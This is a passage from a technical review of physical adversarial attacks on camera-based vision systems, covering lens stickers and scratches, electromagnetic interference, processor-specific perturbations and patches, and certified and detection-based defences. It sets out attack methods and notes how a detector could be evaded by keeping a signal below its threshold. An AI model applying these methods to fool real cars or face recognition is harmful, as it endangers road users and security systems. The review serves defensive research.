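| Stop sign | Envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% |
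| Coffee mug | Candle | 42.7% | 33.0% |

The average success rate is about 53%. The 49.6% in the paper's abstract comes from a simulation with ten dots. The paper doesn't report results for the same videos without the sticker, so the loss of accuracy is unknown. But the pattern of dots clearly matters, because ordinary blur would be very unlikely to make a classifier label a stop sign as a guitar pick in three out of five frames.

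The stop sign itself looks normal because the sticker is on the lens, where someone could still see it. The spots are visible in every picture. Li, Schmidt and Kolter expect viewers to miss them or mistake them for dust, but they didn't ask any viewers whether they noticed the spots.

### A scratch that needs a light

A scratch on the lens is harder to recognize as an attack, because lenses also get scratched in ordinary use. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used scratches to disrupt depth estimation, in which a model judges from a single picture how far away things are. Objects at many different distances could produce the same picture, so the model relies on clues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground.

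The picture looks normal unless a bright, compact light, such as a headlight, shines on the scratch. The scratch then scatters some of the light into a streak across the picture. The streak runs in the direction of the scratch and is centred on the point nearest the light. If the light belongs to the car whose distance the model is estimating, the streak follows that car through the video.

An attacker who uses two scratches chooses only four values, an angle and a position for each scratch, compared with 150,528 when editing a 224 × 224 photograph. To find the best four, He and colleagues simulated streaks on driving videos and checked how a depth model's estimates changed. The search needs only the model's outputs, which an attacker can get from a copy of the model.

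The table shows average results at night, with all changes given as percentages of the true distance. Negative numbers mean the model judged the car to be closer.

| Depth model | Error without scratches | Change from random scratches | Change from scratches designed for "closer" | Change from scratches designed for "farther" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −11.2 | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
| md4all | +13.9 | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
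| DCPI-Depth | +2.9 | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

The paper's headline figure of 32% is the change in md4all's estimate, not its final error. For a car 20 metres away, md4all's estimate would average about 22.8 metres without the scratches and 16.3 metres with them. The estimate shifts by 6.5 metres, but the final error is 3.7 metres because the first 2.8 metres of the shift cancel the model's original overestimate. MonoDepth2 already placed cars too close, so the scratches increased its error.

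The random scratches are a useful control, but a weaker one than they seem. The table gives their average effect. If some scratches make the car seem closer and others farther away, their effects partly cancel, so a small average doesn't prove that a typical accidental scratch is harmless.

The designed scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect on cars that were not used in the search, as long as those cars appeared at similar distances and angles.

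In the physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two cameras together behind transparent covers and scratched only one cover. Outdoors they had no exact distance measurements, so they compared the two cameras' estimates. As a car drove towards the cameras, the scratches had the most effect at around 20 metres, where the estimate rose to about 26 metres in the strongest case. With the car's lights off at night, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by less than 2%, so the effect depended on that light.

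No physical test used random scratches. The best evidence that the design still mattered comes from daytime tests of another model, OVM3D, in which scratches designed for "closer" and "farther" each moved the estimate in the intended direction.

A second lens didn't prevent the problem either. He and colleagues put a scratched cover over one side of a stereo camera, which works out depth by comparing two views. The camera then measured the distance to a surface as about 2 metres when it was really 21. They didn't test cameras mounted behind a windscreen.

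Unlike the sticker paper, this one reports how much the image changed, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For simulated streaks from two scratches, the average PSNR ranged from 33.9 dB in the mildest condition to 27.0 dB in the strongest. Changing every pixel value by 8 levels gives about 30 dB, so by this measure the streaks are comparable to an ordinary noise budget.

PSNR averages over the whole picture, but a streak covers only part of it. At 27.0 dB, the typical change is about 11 levels per value. If the streaks covered a twentieth of the picture and left the rest unchanged, the typical change inside them would be about 51 levels.

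He and colleagues treat a higher PSNR as a sign of stealthiness, but their main argument is that people who see the streak will blame a worn or dirty lens. That argument doesn't depend on how large the change is, and a plausible flare could be very bright. They report no test of whether people notice the scratch or suspect the streak.

### Stray signals in the electronics

Inside the camera, electrical signals carry the picture from the sensor to the processor. The wires and circuit tracks they travel along also act as antennas, so a strong enough radio signal nearby is added to the picture data. People can't see radio waves, and the light from the stop sign is unchanged, so the scene looks normal to anyone who doesn't notice the transmitter.

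The effect depends on the sensor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* that earlier attacks could control individual pixels on CCD sensors, which scientific and industrial cameras still use. Attackers had less control over the more common CMOS sensors and mostly produced purple stripes, which appear when data packets are lost on the way to the processor.

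Zhang and colleagues found a different effect on a CMOS sensor. Their signal covered the picture with translucent red, green and blue bands without causing packet loss. They think the signal is highly likely to act directly on the sensor's pixels, not on data in transit, but they leave the exact mechanism to future work.

They photographed 93 street scenes on a screen, with and without the signal, and gave the pictures to six object detectors. Any moiré from the screen could affect both sets. The table shows recall, the share of labelled people, vehicles and traffic lights that each detector found.

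| Detector | Without the signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|
| yolo5nu | 71.9% | 51.3% |
| yolo8n | 75.0% | 55.5% |
| yolo10n | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| yolo11n | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| DETR | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.2% | 73.5% |

The four YOLO detectors lost 16 to 21 percentage points, while Faster R-CNN lost less than one. The bands weren't calculated to fool a particular detector, so these losses measure how much coloured bands impair each detector, not its robustness to a crafted attack. The antenna was about 5 cm from an exposed cable, and the results don't show whether the signal would work from farther away or through a car's bodywork.

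In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) displayed the faces of 50 people on a laptop and filmed them with the front camera of an unopened phone, with and without interference from a wire loop no more than 3 cm away. The interference put vertical lines of changing colour across the picture.

They then ran seven face-matching programs, which decide whether two pictures show the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that a program rejects. This rate depends on how strictly the program is set, so the table reports it at the strictest setting tested, where about 0.1% of comparisons between different people should wrongly pass.

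| Program | False non-matches without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |
| VeriLook | 0% | 22.0% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka count the attack as successful on five of the seven programs, but the effect was large only on VeriLook and DINOv3. On the other three, the increase was two or three percentage points, with standard deviations of about 20. At the next setting, GhostFaceNet did slightly better with interference than without it. DINOv3, which failed completely, is a general-purpose vision model, while the two unaffected programs were trained on large collections of faces.

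The paper also reports that the attack succeeded on 56% to 58% of people for the three programs with small rises in error rate. It counts any increase in a person's error rate as a success, so about half the people would count as successes if the interference had no effect and the rates varied at random.

The results are hard to apply to a locked phone, for two reasons. The strictest setting, 0.1%, was based on 1,225 comparisons between different people, so it depends on about one comparison. The paper also describes comparing frames from the same video clip, whereas a phone compares a new picture with one it stored earlier, presumably taken without interference.

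Fitzsimmons and Czajka call the lines "subtle to human observers" but report no test with observers. A person nearby could see the loop around the phone, but someone who sees only the picture would probably suspect a faulty camera.

### Why the processor can spread the error

Zhang and colleagues report that an image processor can't remove interference, although it removes ordinary sensor noise. They don't trace what happens to the signal inside the processor, but the basic steps of processing suggest two ways it can make an error larger.

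Demosaicing spreads each reading over its neighbours. If interference raises one red reading by 80 levels, the simplest method, averaging, raises the red value by 40 levels at each of the four sites beside it and by 20 at each of the four diagonal sites.

| Added to the red value | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row above | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Same row | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Row below | 20 | 40 | 20 |

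One false reading has become nine false values, each off by more than a budget of 8 levels. The changes now total 320 levels, four times the original. Smoothing might reduce an isolated error like this, but a long stripe looks much like a real edge, which denoising software is designed to preserve.

Lost data can do more damage, because the processor assigns a colour to each reading based on its position. If a row of readings goes missing and the later rows move up to fill the gap, the processor treats every green reading below the gap as red or blue, and every red or blue reading as green.

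On a grey wall, the green sites might read 100 and the red and blue sites 50. The processor normally doubles red and blue to balance the colours, which gives a neutral 100, 100, 100. After the shift, it treats the green sites' readings of 100 as red and blue and still doubles them, to 200, and it treats the readings of 50 as green. The wall comes out as 200, 50, 200, which is purple, and the colours stay wrong until the rows line up again.

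### An attack on one camera and not another

Processors differ in how they treat the same raw image, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, designed changes that fool a classifier when one processor handles the picture but not when another does. Let *f*_A stand for the chosen processor followed by the classifier, and let *f*ᵢ stand for each of the other processors followed by the same classifier. The attacker looks for a change δ to the raw image *x* that minimizes

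$$J\big(f_A(x+\delta),\,k\big) + \sum_i J\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where *J* measures the mismatch between two answers. The first term pushes the chosen camera towards the wrong label *k*, and the others keep the remaining cameras' answers as they were.

Commercial image processors are sealed hardware, so nobody can compute a gradient through them. Phan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each processor and used the network's gradients instead. The first networks produced pictures that looked right, but the attacks based on their gradients were often poor. The attacks improved after the team trained the networks further on slightly altered versions of the pictures they meant to attack.

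The experiments covered two commercial image processors and two simple software ones, using photographs of pictures on a monitor. The comparison was an ordinary attack that ignored the other processors.

| Processor attacked | Ordinary attack: success | Ordinary attack: other processors fooled | Camera-specific attack: success | Camera-specific attack: other processors fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
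| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4–39.7% | 92.2% | 0–4.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 | 94.4% | 14.5–34.3% | 93.8% | 0–4.8% |
| Software with smoothing | 97.3% | 18.9–94.3% | 97.3% | 0–4.7% |
| Software without smoothing | 98.2% | 23.3–40.4% | 98.2% | 0–4.8% |

Making the attack specific to one camera had almost no downside. Even the ordinary attack often failed on other processors, which suggests that results from one camera don't reliably predict results from another.

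The camera took a clean photograph and software then changed the raw image, although the paper calls this a physical attack. An attacker would have to alter the readings between the sensor and the processor. Radio interference reaches the same part of the camera, but on CMOS sensors it has so far produced stripes and bands rather than a chosen change to each reading.

The budget was 2,000 on the raw scale. If that scale runs to 65,535, as in a 16-bit file, 2,000 is about 3% of the range, or just under 8 levels out of 255. After gamma correction, a change of that size could add about 23 levels in a dark area but only about 4 in a bright one. Phan and colleagues saw one processor suppress the change in dark areas, while others didn't. They call the changes imperceptible but don't report how much the finished pictures differ or any test with viewers.

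In a second experiment, they kept the same processor and changed the lens. This time they altered the picture on the monitor, with a budget of 0.08, or about 20 levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1. They needed a larger budget because capture weakens the change. About 90% of attacks on the targeted lens succeeded, and under 10% carried over to the other one. Each lens blurs some sizes of detail more than others, and they think the attack exploits this. Here the scene itself was altered, and a person facing the monitor could look directly at the altered picture.

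Camera-specific attacks are hard to investigate. If someone photographs the same monitor with another camera, the same classifier will probably label the photo correctly, and the failure will look like a fault in the first camera.

### Patches that work on many cameras

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues had the opposite aim of making a printed patch that hides a person from a detector whatever camera takes the picture. One program improves the patch, while another tries to make it fail by adjusting six settings of a simulated image processor, including colour, tone and noise removal. After many rounds of this, the final patch works even with the settings least favourable to it.

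Wei and colleagues photographed each patch 20 times with each of six cameras, four of them in phones. They also tested an earlier patch from 2019 and versions of their own method with parts left out.

| Patch | Lowest success rate on any camera | Highest | Average of six cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (2019) | 0% | 35% | 17.5% |
| New method without the simulated processor | 55% | 85% | 70% |
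| With the processor, but no contest over its settings | 50% | 80% | 68% |
| Full method | 90% | 100% | 96% |

Most of the improvement over the 2019 patch came before the design took any camera into account. Adding a simulated processor with fixed settings didn't help, but the contest raised the average from 68% to 96%. With 20 photographs per camera, one photograph changes a camera's rate by five percentage points, so small differences between cameras mean little.

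The paper argues that image processing naturally weakens attacks, but its simulations don't clearly support this. Under four processor settings, the new patch succeeded between 57% and 74% of the time, compared with 54% on unprocessed pictures. A patch of random noise also hid slightly more people after processing, so the processing itself may have made people harder to detect.

These patches are a fifth of a person's height and plainly visible to bystanders and in the photograph. The change comes from the patches, not the camera, but the camera's processing affects whether the attack works.

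### Imitating a camera in software

*ISPCloak*, from July 2026, passes generated images through a simulated camera to mislead deepfake detectors. The attacker needs only the image file, and there is no physical scene for a bystander to inspect. If the reference is the generated image before processing, a tone curve alone could change many pixel values by more than 8 levels. Viewers would have little reason to object, since they expect photographs to show the effects of camera processing.

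### How the attacks compare

The table compares the attacks tested with real cameras. "Untested" means that the paper reports no test with observers.

| Attack | Stage | Access needed | Visible at the scene | Visible in the recorded image | Pixel distance reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera stickers | Lens | The camera, and full access to the model | Only on the lens | Faint spots in every picture; suspicion untested | No |
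| Lens scratches | Lens or its cover | The camera once, and a copy of the model | Only on the lens, as apparent wear; untested | Streaks under a bright light; suspicion untested | PSNR for simulated pictures; none for real ones |
| Rainbow bands | Sensor electronics | An antenna about 5 cm from the cable | Only the equipment | Coloured bands; suspicion untested | No |
| Interference with face matching | Sensor electronics | A loop within 3 cm of the phone | Only the equipment | Coloured lines, which the paper calls subtle; untested | No |
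| Processor-specific changes | Raw image, before the processor | The raw data, the model and the processor's output | Nothing | Described as imperceptible; untested | Budget of 2,000 on raw values; none for finished pictures |
| Lens-specific changes | Displayed picture, then the lens | The display, the model and the camera's output | The altered picture on the monitor; untested | Untested | Budget of 0.08 on the displayed picture; none for the photograph |
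| Camera-agnostic patches | Scene, then the processor | A place for the patch, and the model | A printed patch | The patch | Patch size: a fifth of the person's height |

The missing distances aren't always hard to obtain. Li, Schmidt and Kolter used a stationary camera to photograph the same view with and without a dot, so the picture without the dot is a good reference image. Fitzsimmons and Czajka filmed the same faces with the interference on and off. The two cameras in the scratch experiment recorded at the same moment but were about 3 cm apart, so someone would have to align their pictures before comparing them pixel by pixel.

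## What budget-based defences cover, and what can be added

Researchers have built most defences for the norm ball, where they can state exactly what the attacker may change. A photograph with flicker stripes or a streak of lens flare usually lies outside the ball, where these defences have no guarantee of working, although they may still help.

### Training on the worst picture in the ball

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, attacks a network while training it. As Bartoldson and colleagues set it out for CIFAR-10, it looks for the weights *w* that solve

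$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

For a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker chooses the change δ within the budget that maximises the loss *L*. The defender adjusts the weights to minimise the average of this maximum loss.

Finding the exact maximum for a deep network is impractical, so training uses projected gradient descent (PGD) instead. Bartoldson and colleagues run ten steps of 2 levels on each training picture, then update the weights using the altered version. With a ten-step attack, each round of training takes nine times as much computation. Their best network also needed 300 million artificial pictures. They estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 thumbnails would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of 2024.

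The training guarantees nothing about any particular picture. PGD may miss the worst change, and a low loss on the training pictures doesn't ensure a low loss on new ones. Researchers therefore attack the finished network and report its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it still labels correctly after every attack they tried. A better attack can only lower this figure. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that many tests use mismatched models, unverified code or unequal amounts of computing, which can create a false sense of security. AutoAttack reduces the problem by running the same four attacks on every model.

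*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models, which date from 2018 to 2024, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. It labels 93.6% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them.

| Pictures | Budget in levels | Models | Average accuracy, clean | Average accuracy, attacked | Clean accuracy lost to the training |
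|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because Bunzel found an exact match for all 30 models. On full-sized photographs, which are closer than thumbnails to what a car's camera produces, the average defended model fails on more than half of the attacked pictures at a budget of only 4.

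### A proof with a radius

Certification replaces the search for attacks with a proof that none exists inside a stated region. Randomised smoothing does this by adding random noise to many copies of a picture, classifying each copy and returning the commonest label. Suppose the noise on each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the commonest label has a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is more than half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every picture within an L2 distance of

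$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and changing the picture moves the cloud. In the worst case for the defender, all the copies with other labels lie behind a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. If 99% of the copies have the original label, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. The attacker has to move the cloud that far before half of it crosses the boundary and the most common label can change.

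With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 64 levels) and *p* = 0.99, the radius is

$$R = 0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58,$$

or about 148 levels of L2 distance. An attacker could change a single value by 100 levels and stay inside. On a CIFAR-10 thumbnail he could move every value by 2 levels, which gives a distance of 111, but not by 3. On a 224 × 224 photograph he couldn't even move every value by 1, because that already gives a distance of 388. To cover every change allowed by an L∞ budget of 8 on such a photograph, the radius would have to be about 21 times as large.

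The proof holds against any attack inside the radius, including attacks not yet invented. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, and it shows only that the label, which may be wrong, stays the same. It also depends on an estimate of *p*. To be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99, the defender needs at least 688 noisy copies, even if they all get the same label. A car classifying camera images would have to do this many times a second.

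### Why neither promise reaches the photograph

The adversarial training loss depends only on the network's outputs inside the norm balls around the training pictures. Two networks with identical outputs inside those balls would have the same loss, but could give opposite outputs for a picture whose stripes change some rows by 44 levels. Robust accuracy has the same limit, because it measures outputs only inside the balls around the test pictures.

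Drawing a new ball around the striped photograph doesn't solve the problem, because the harmful change happens before the defence receives the picture. If the stripes make a model label a coffee mug as perfume, a certificate for that photograph shows only that small further changes won't alter that label.

Some protection could still extend beyond the noise budget. A network trained to ignore faint noise might rely more on shapes and less on texture, which might help it handle changes that were not in its training data. The evidence is thin, and most of it concerns edited image files.

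*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the L∞ ranking and reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" that averages 23.5 percentage points. The term seems to mean that accuracy falls by about that much when the attacker can choose the norm. Several of these models have a robust accuracy of 63% to 66% at 8/255, so a fall of that size would leave them at roughly 40%. Strong attacks usually bring an undefended network close to zero, so the models seem to keep some protection when the norm changes, though they lose a good deal of it.

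Changing the norm is a mild test, because the attacker is still adding noise to a file. Fazlija and colleagues tested recolouring attacks, which are a harder test, and the best of them succeeded on 92% of images even though the network had been trained against small noise. We can't tell whether that training helped at all without running the same attacks on a version of the network without it.

Borji reports that networks trained on one kind of random noise cope with that kind but fail on others, even on patterns that resemble the training noise. If this is also true of camera effects, a network would need training images with stripes and streaks to resist them. Testing an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of one network on photographs of the same attacked scenes would settle much of this.

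### Learned distances

If pixel norms match human perception so poorly, a defender could try a distance that matches it better. The most widely used is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). It runs both pictures through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses instead of the pixels. In the notation of Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, it is

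$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_j \frac{1}{W_j H_j}\sum_{h,w} \big\|\phi^j_{hw}(x) - \phi^j_{hw}(x_0)\big\|_2^2,$$

where φʲ stands for the weighted responses at layer *j*, which form a grid of *W*ⱼ by *H*ⱼ positions. The developers set the weights using thousands of human judgements about which of two distorted pictures looks closer to an original.

Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS as a budget in 2021. Their perceptual adversarial training keeps the formula above but lets the attacker make any change up to a chosen LPIPS distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports that Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS agreed well with people's opinions of adversarial images, and that ordinary norm attacks fell almost entirely within the new budget. The defence also generalised to kinds of attack not used in training.

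LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. Ghildyal and Liu started with 12,227 sets of pictures for which people unanimously agreed which of two distorted versions was closer to the original. They then altered the closer version slightly until a perceptual distance ranked it as farther. This worked against every perceptual distance they tested, old and new. One of the attacks changed a single pixel and needed only the distance's output.

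Ghazanfari and colleagues found that changes of at most 0.05, or about 13 levels, could push nearly every photograph in an ImageNet set past an LPIPS distance of 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues' results suggest that people can see a difference at distances above that. Most participants in Redgrave and Czajka's survey spotted noise of 8 levels, so it is doubtful that the changes are nearly imperceptible, as Ghazanfari and colleagues call them. But even if people can just see the changes, LPIPS greatly overstates how visible they are.

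This kind of error hurts the defender because a picture that looks almost the same to people can lie outside the perceptual budget, and the training doesn't cover pictures outside it.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also trained a more robust version of the distance, R-LPIPS, on attacked pictures. They then used it to attack two networks that had undergone perceptual training. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 pictures the networks still labelled correctly.

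| Network | Gradient attack, LPIPS | Penalty attack, LPIPS | Gradient attack, R-LPIPS | Penalty attack, R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with its own responses as the distance | 13.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained with AlexNet's responses | 26.6% | 9.8% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

They conclude that stronger attacks easily break the defence, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Every attack had a limit of 0.5, yet R-LPIPS gave much smaller values than LPIPS when they tested both on small adversarial changes. A limit of 0.5 in R-LPIPS may therefore allow larger changes, and the pictures would need to be tested with viewers. This objection doesn't apply to the penalty attack with plain LPIPS, which had already cut accuracy to below 10%.

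R-LPIPS withstands attacks better than ordinary LPIPS, but they still make it less accurate. On one group of distortions, ordinary LPIPS matched human judgments 83.5% of the time, falling to 68.9% when an attacker could change both pictures by up to 8 levels. R-LPIPS fell from 83.0% to 73.7%.

Even a perfect learned distance would still need a reference image, which an attack through a camera doesn't provide.

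### Limits on the scene and the camera

A defender can avoid the missing reference by limiting the causes of a change instead of its effect on the pixels. Suppose a camera with *H* rows photographs a scene under a flickering lamp. The attacker may choose five numbers, and row *v* receives its normal light multiplied by

$$m_\theta(v) = 2^{e}\Big[1 + a\cos\!\big(2\pi(nv/H + q)\big)\Big].$$

Here *e* is the change in exposure in stops, *a* the strength of the stripes, *n* their number and *q* their position. The fifth number, φ, is the camera's angle to the sign. The threat model then consists of the permitted ranges:

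$$\Theta = \big\{(e,a,n,q,\varphi) : |e| \le \tfrac13,\; 0 \le a \le 0.5,\; 5 \le n \le 30,\; 0 \le q < 1,\; |\varphi| \le 30^\circ\big\}.$$

A robust model must correctly label *C*(*s*; θ), the photograph of scene *s* with settings θ, for every θ in the set Θ. Adversarial training can maximise the loss over Θ instead of over a norm ball. Attackers already use similar sets in expectation over transformation, but they average over them instead of looking for the worst case.

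With a gamma of 2.2, this set allows a mid-grey value of 128 to fall to about 84 or rise to about 171, more than five times the change allowed by a budget of 8. It also excludes almost every noise pattern in the norm ball, because neighbouring pixels in a row can't change independently in this set. A model could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

Five numbers are much easier to search than 150,528 pixel values. Ten settings of each give 100,000 photographs per scene, which a computer can simulate and classify one by one. The results would show at what stripe strength or angle the model starts to fail. They wouldn't prove anything about settings between the ones tested.

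The set includes only regular, colourless stripes, not the irregular, coloured ones GhostStripe uses. It leaves out lens scratches, stickers, radio interference, and stripes combined with ordinary pixel noise. If *C* is a simulation, the set also omits anything the real camera does that the software doesn't, such as adjusting its exposure when the lamp comes on. An attacker can use anything the set omits. The ranges don't determine whether anyone would notice an attack, so the defender still needs observers to test that.

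### Checks at the camera

Changing the exposure at random from picture to picture would make designed stripes less reliable. If a lamp's stripes are strong at an exposure of 0.5 ms and vanish at 2 ms, a camera that switches between the two will record them only in the shorter exposures, which software could treat as a warning. But the longer exposure lets in four times as much light, which would turn bright parts of a daytime scene white unless the camera compensated. An attacker who expected the switching could also add slower flicker, which still produces stripes at longer exposures.

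A second camera helps only if the attack affects the two cameras differently. A second camera with a different processor would probably expose Phan and colleagues' processor-specific changes, but the camera-agnostic patches would usually fool both.

Sensor data can reveal some attacks more directly. Many image sensors have a few columns of covered pixels, called optically black pixels, which the camera uses to find its zero level. Nothing in the scene can change their readings, but radio interference in the wiring does. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that calculates how widely these readings vary in each frame and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold set for that sensor.

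On four sensors, this rule scored between 0.980 and 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of attacked and clean frames. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that misses and false alarms were equally common, each rate was between 0.9% and 4.2%. The check takes 0.000135 seconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A neural network separated the frames almost perfectly but needed 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for each, too slow for video at 30 frames a second.

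The detector also picked up signals too weak to produce clearly visible colour bands. With the antenna 20 cm away, the bands disappeared and the black readings returned to normal, so there was nothing to detect.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have almost no chance of evading the detector for a full second. For the sensor with a miss rate of 2.7%, they multiply that rate by itself for each of 30 frames:

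$$0.027^{30} \approx 9 \times 10^{-48}.$$

This calculation assumes that frames are independent, but an attacker's signal stays much the same from one frame to the next, so if it falls below the threshold once, it will probably do so again. The calculation is reasonable for an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, but not for one who tunes the signal to stay just below the threshold. The better argument for the detector in that second case is that weaker signals also do less damage. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 2.7% means about 49 false alarms a minute, which is why Zhang and colleagues suggest acting only when a majority of recent frames trigger the alarm.

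The detector works because light can't reach the black pixels, and for the same reason it can't detect attacks that use light. Flicker, lens scratches and stickers would leave those pixels' readings unchanged. Köhler and colleagues' stripe classifier and Domeke and colleagues' exposure filter cover some of those cases, so a camera would need several checks, each with its own false alarms.

### Certified protection against visible patches

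A visible patch exceeds any small L∞ budget, but it covers only part of the image, and a defender can base a proof on that limit. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attacker may put anything inside one region of each image, as long as the region fits in a square of known size, and may move the region from image to image.

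The defence covers parts of the picture with masks, spaced closely enough that at least one will hide the whole patch, wherever it is. For example, a mask 75 pixels wide that moves in steps of 38 pixels is enough for any patch up to 38 pixels wide. But nobody knows which mask hides the patch.

The system therefore masks one region and calculates the robot's next movements. It then recalculates with each of the masks added as a second mask. At least one of these second masks hides the patch, so the attacker can't influence that result. If all the results are close to the first, the first is close to one the attacker couldn't influence, and the robot can use the first result. If not, the system tries a different first mask. If no first mask passes, the robot uses the result from the best one, without a certificate.

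"Close" needs a definition, because two good movements are rarely identical. Lu and colleagues set the tolerance using runs without an attack. In their main tests, they chose it so that at least half of these runs should pass the check at every step, so up to half may fail even without an attack. A looser tolerance would pass more runs but give the attacker more influence over the movements.

The table shows the share of tasks the robot completed under attack. A certified success is a completed task in which every step also passed the check.

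| Setting | Model | Completed with the defence | Completed and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, patch | OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Simulation, patch | π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| Simulation, patch | π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |
| Simulation, altered object texture | OpenVLA-OFT | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| Simulation, altered object texture | π0.5 | 94.5% | 88.5% |
| Real robot, patch | π0.5 | 60% | 30% |

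The real robot made ten attempts in each condition. It succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with one, and six times with the patch and the defence. The two extra successes with the defence could easily be luck. Only three of the six successes were certified, a much lower share than in simulation.

The certificate holds even if the attacker knows all about the defence, as long as the patch fits the square. It shows that the robot's movements are close to those made with the patch hidden, but not that the robot will complete the task. For that, the robot must also cope with two parts of its view hidden. The defence also needs more computing time. With 64 masks, one of the settings Lu and colleagues tried, each decision takes at least 65 runs of the model, and more than 4,000 if every first mask is fully checked. The software saves time by dropping a first mask as soon as one result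 is too far off.

Many of the camera attacks don't fit inside the square. Flicker stripes cross the full width of the picture, and a streak from a scratched lens may too. A mask large enough to cover them would also cover most of the scene.

### The argument over norm budgets

Borji thinks that the norm budget has led the field to study a "somewhat contrived" problem. An attacker has little need to be imperceptible, he argues, because nobody checks every picture that a large system processes, and an attacker can wait until no one is watching. Mistakes caused by visible changes do just as much harm and may be more common. He would count any altered picture *x′* as adversarial if

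$$g(x') = g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne g(x),$$

where *g* is the true label according to experts and *f* is the model's answer. This definition has no ε, so it also covers flicker stripes. Borji intends it to make the problem harder, so that fewer models can pass.

Borji's definition describes attacks captured by a camera much better than a norm ball does. But *g* is a person. Software can check whether a picture is within 8 levels of another, but not whether experts would still call it a stop sign, so nobody can run his test automatically or prove that a model passes it.

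Defenders of the budget, such as Carlini and colleagues, avoid that difficulty by treating the norm ball as a minimal test. Progress has been slow even on thumbnails, which suggests the test is still worth running. But some attacked thumbnails no longer fit their labels, so Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that produce only valid pictures.

Firm proofs are possible without a norm budget, although some supporters of these budgets say otherwise. CertVLA, for example, proves something about changes of any strength inside a square. A proof needs a precisely defined set of pictures, and the set doesn't have to be small or based on pixel distance. In principle, a set such as Θ could also support proofs about a simulated camera, but a proof about a real camera would depend on how accurate the simulation is.

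The two sides are therefore arguing partly about different uses of the norm ball. It is hard to replace for comparing training methods. But a score at 8/255 is very weak evidence that a camera system is safe from someone standing beside the road, and Borji has the better case on that point.

### Tests on cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a car in real driving. A result from one car doesn't show how common the weakness is, or how much danger these attacks pose outside the laboratory.

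Wang and colleagues ran broader tests, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Only two of their 30 combinations of attack and car worked, both by hiding stop signs from the same car model. Published success rates were a poor guide to which cars were at risk. The original papers had reported transfer rates of only 18.9% and 46.1% for the two methods that worked. A third method, with a reported rate of 89.8%, failed on all four models, although it had already fooled a commercial car.

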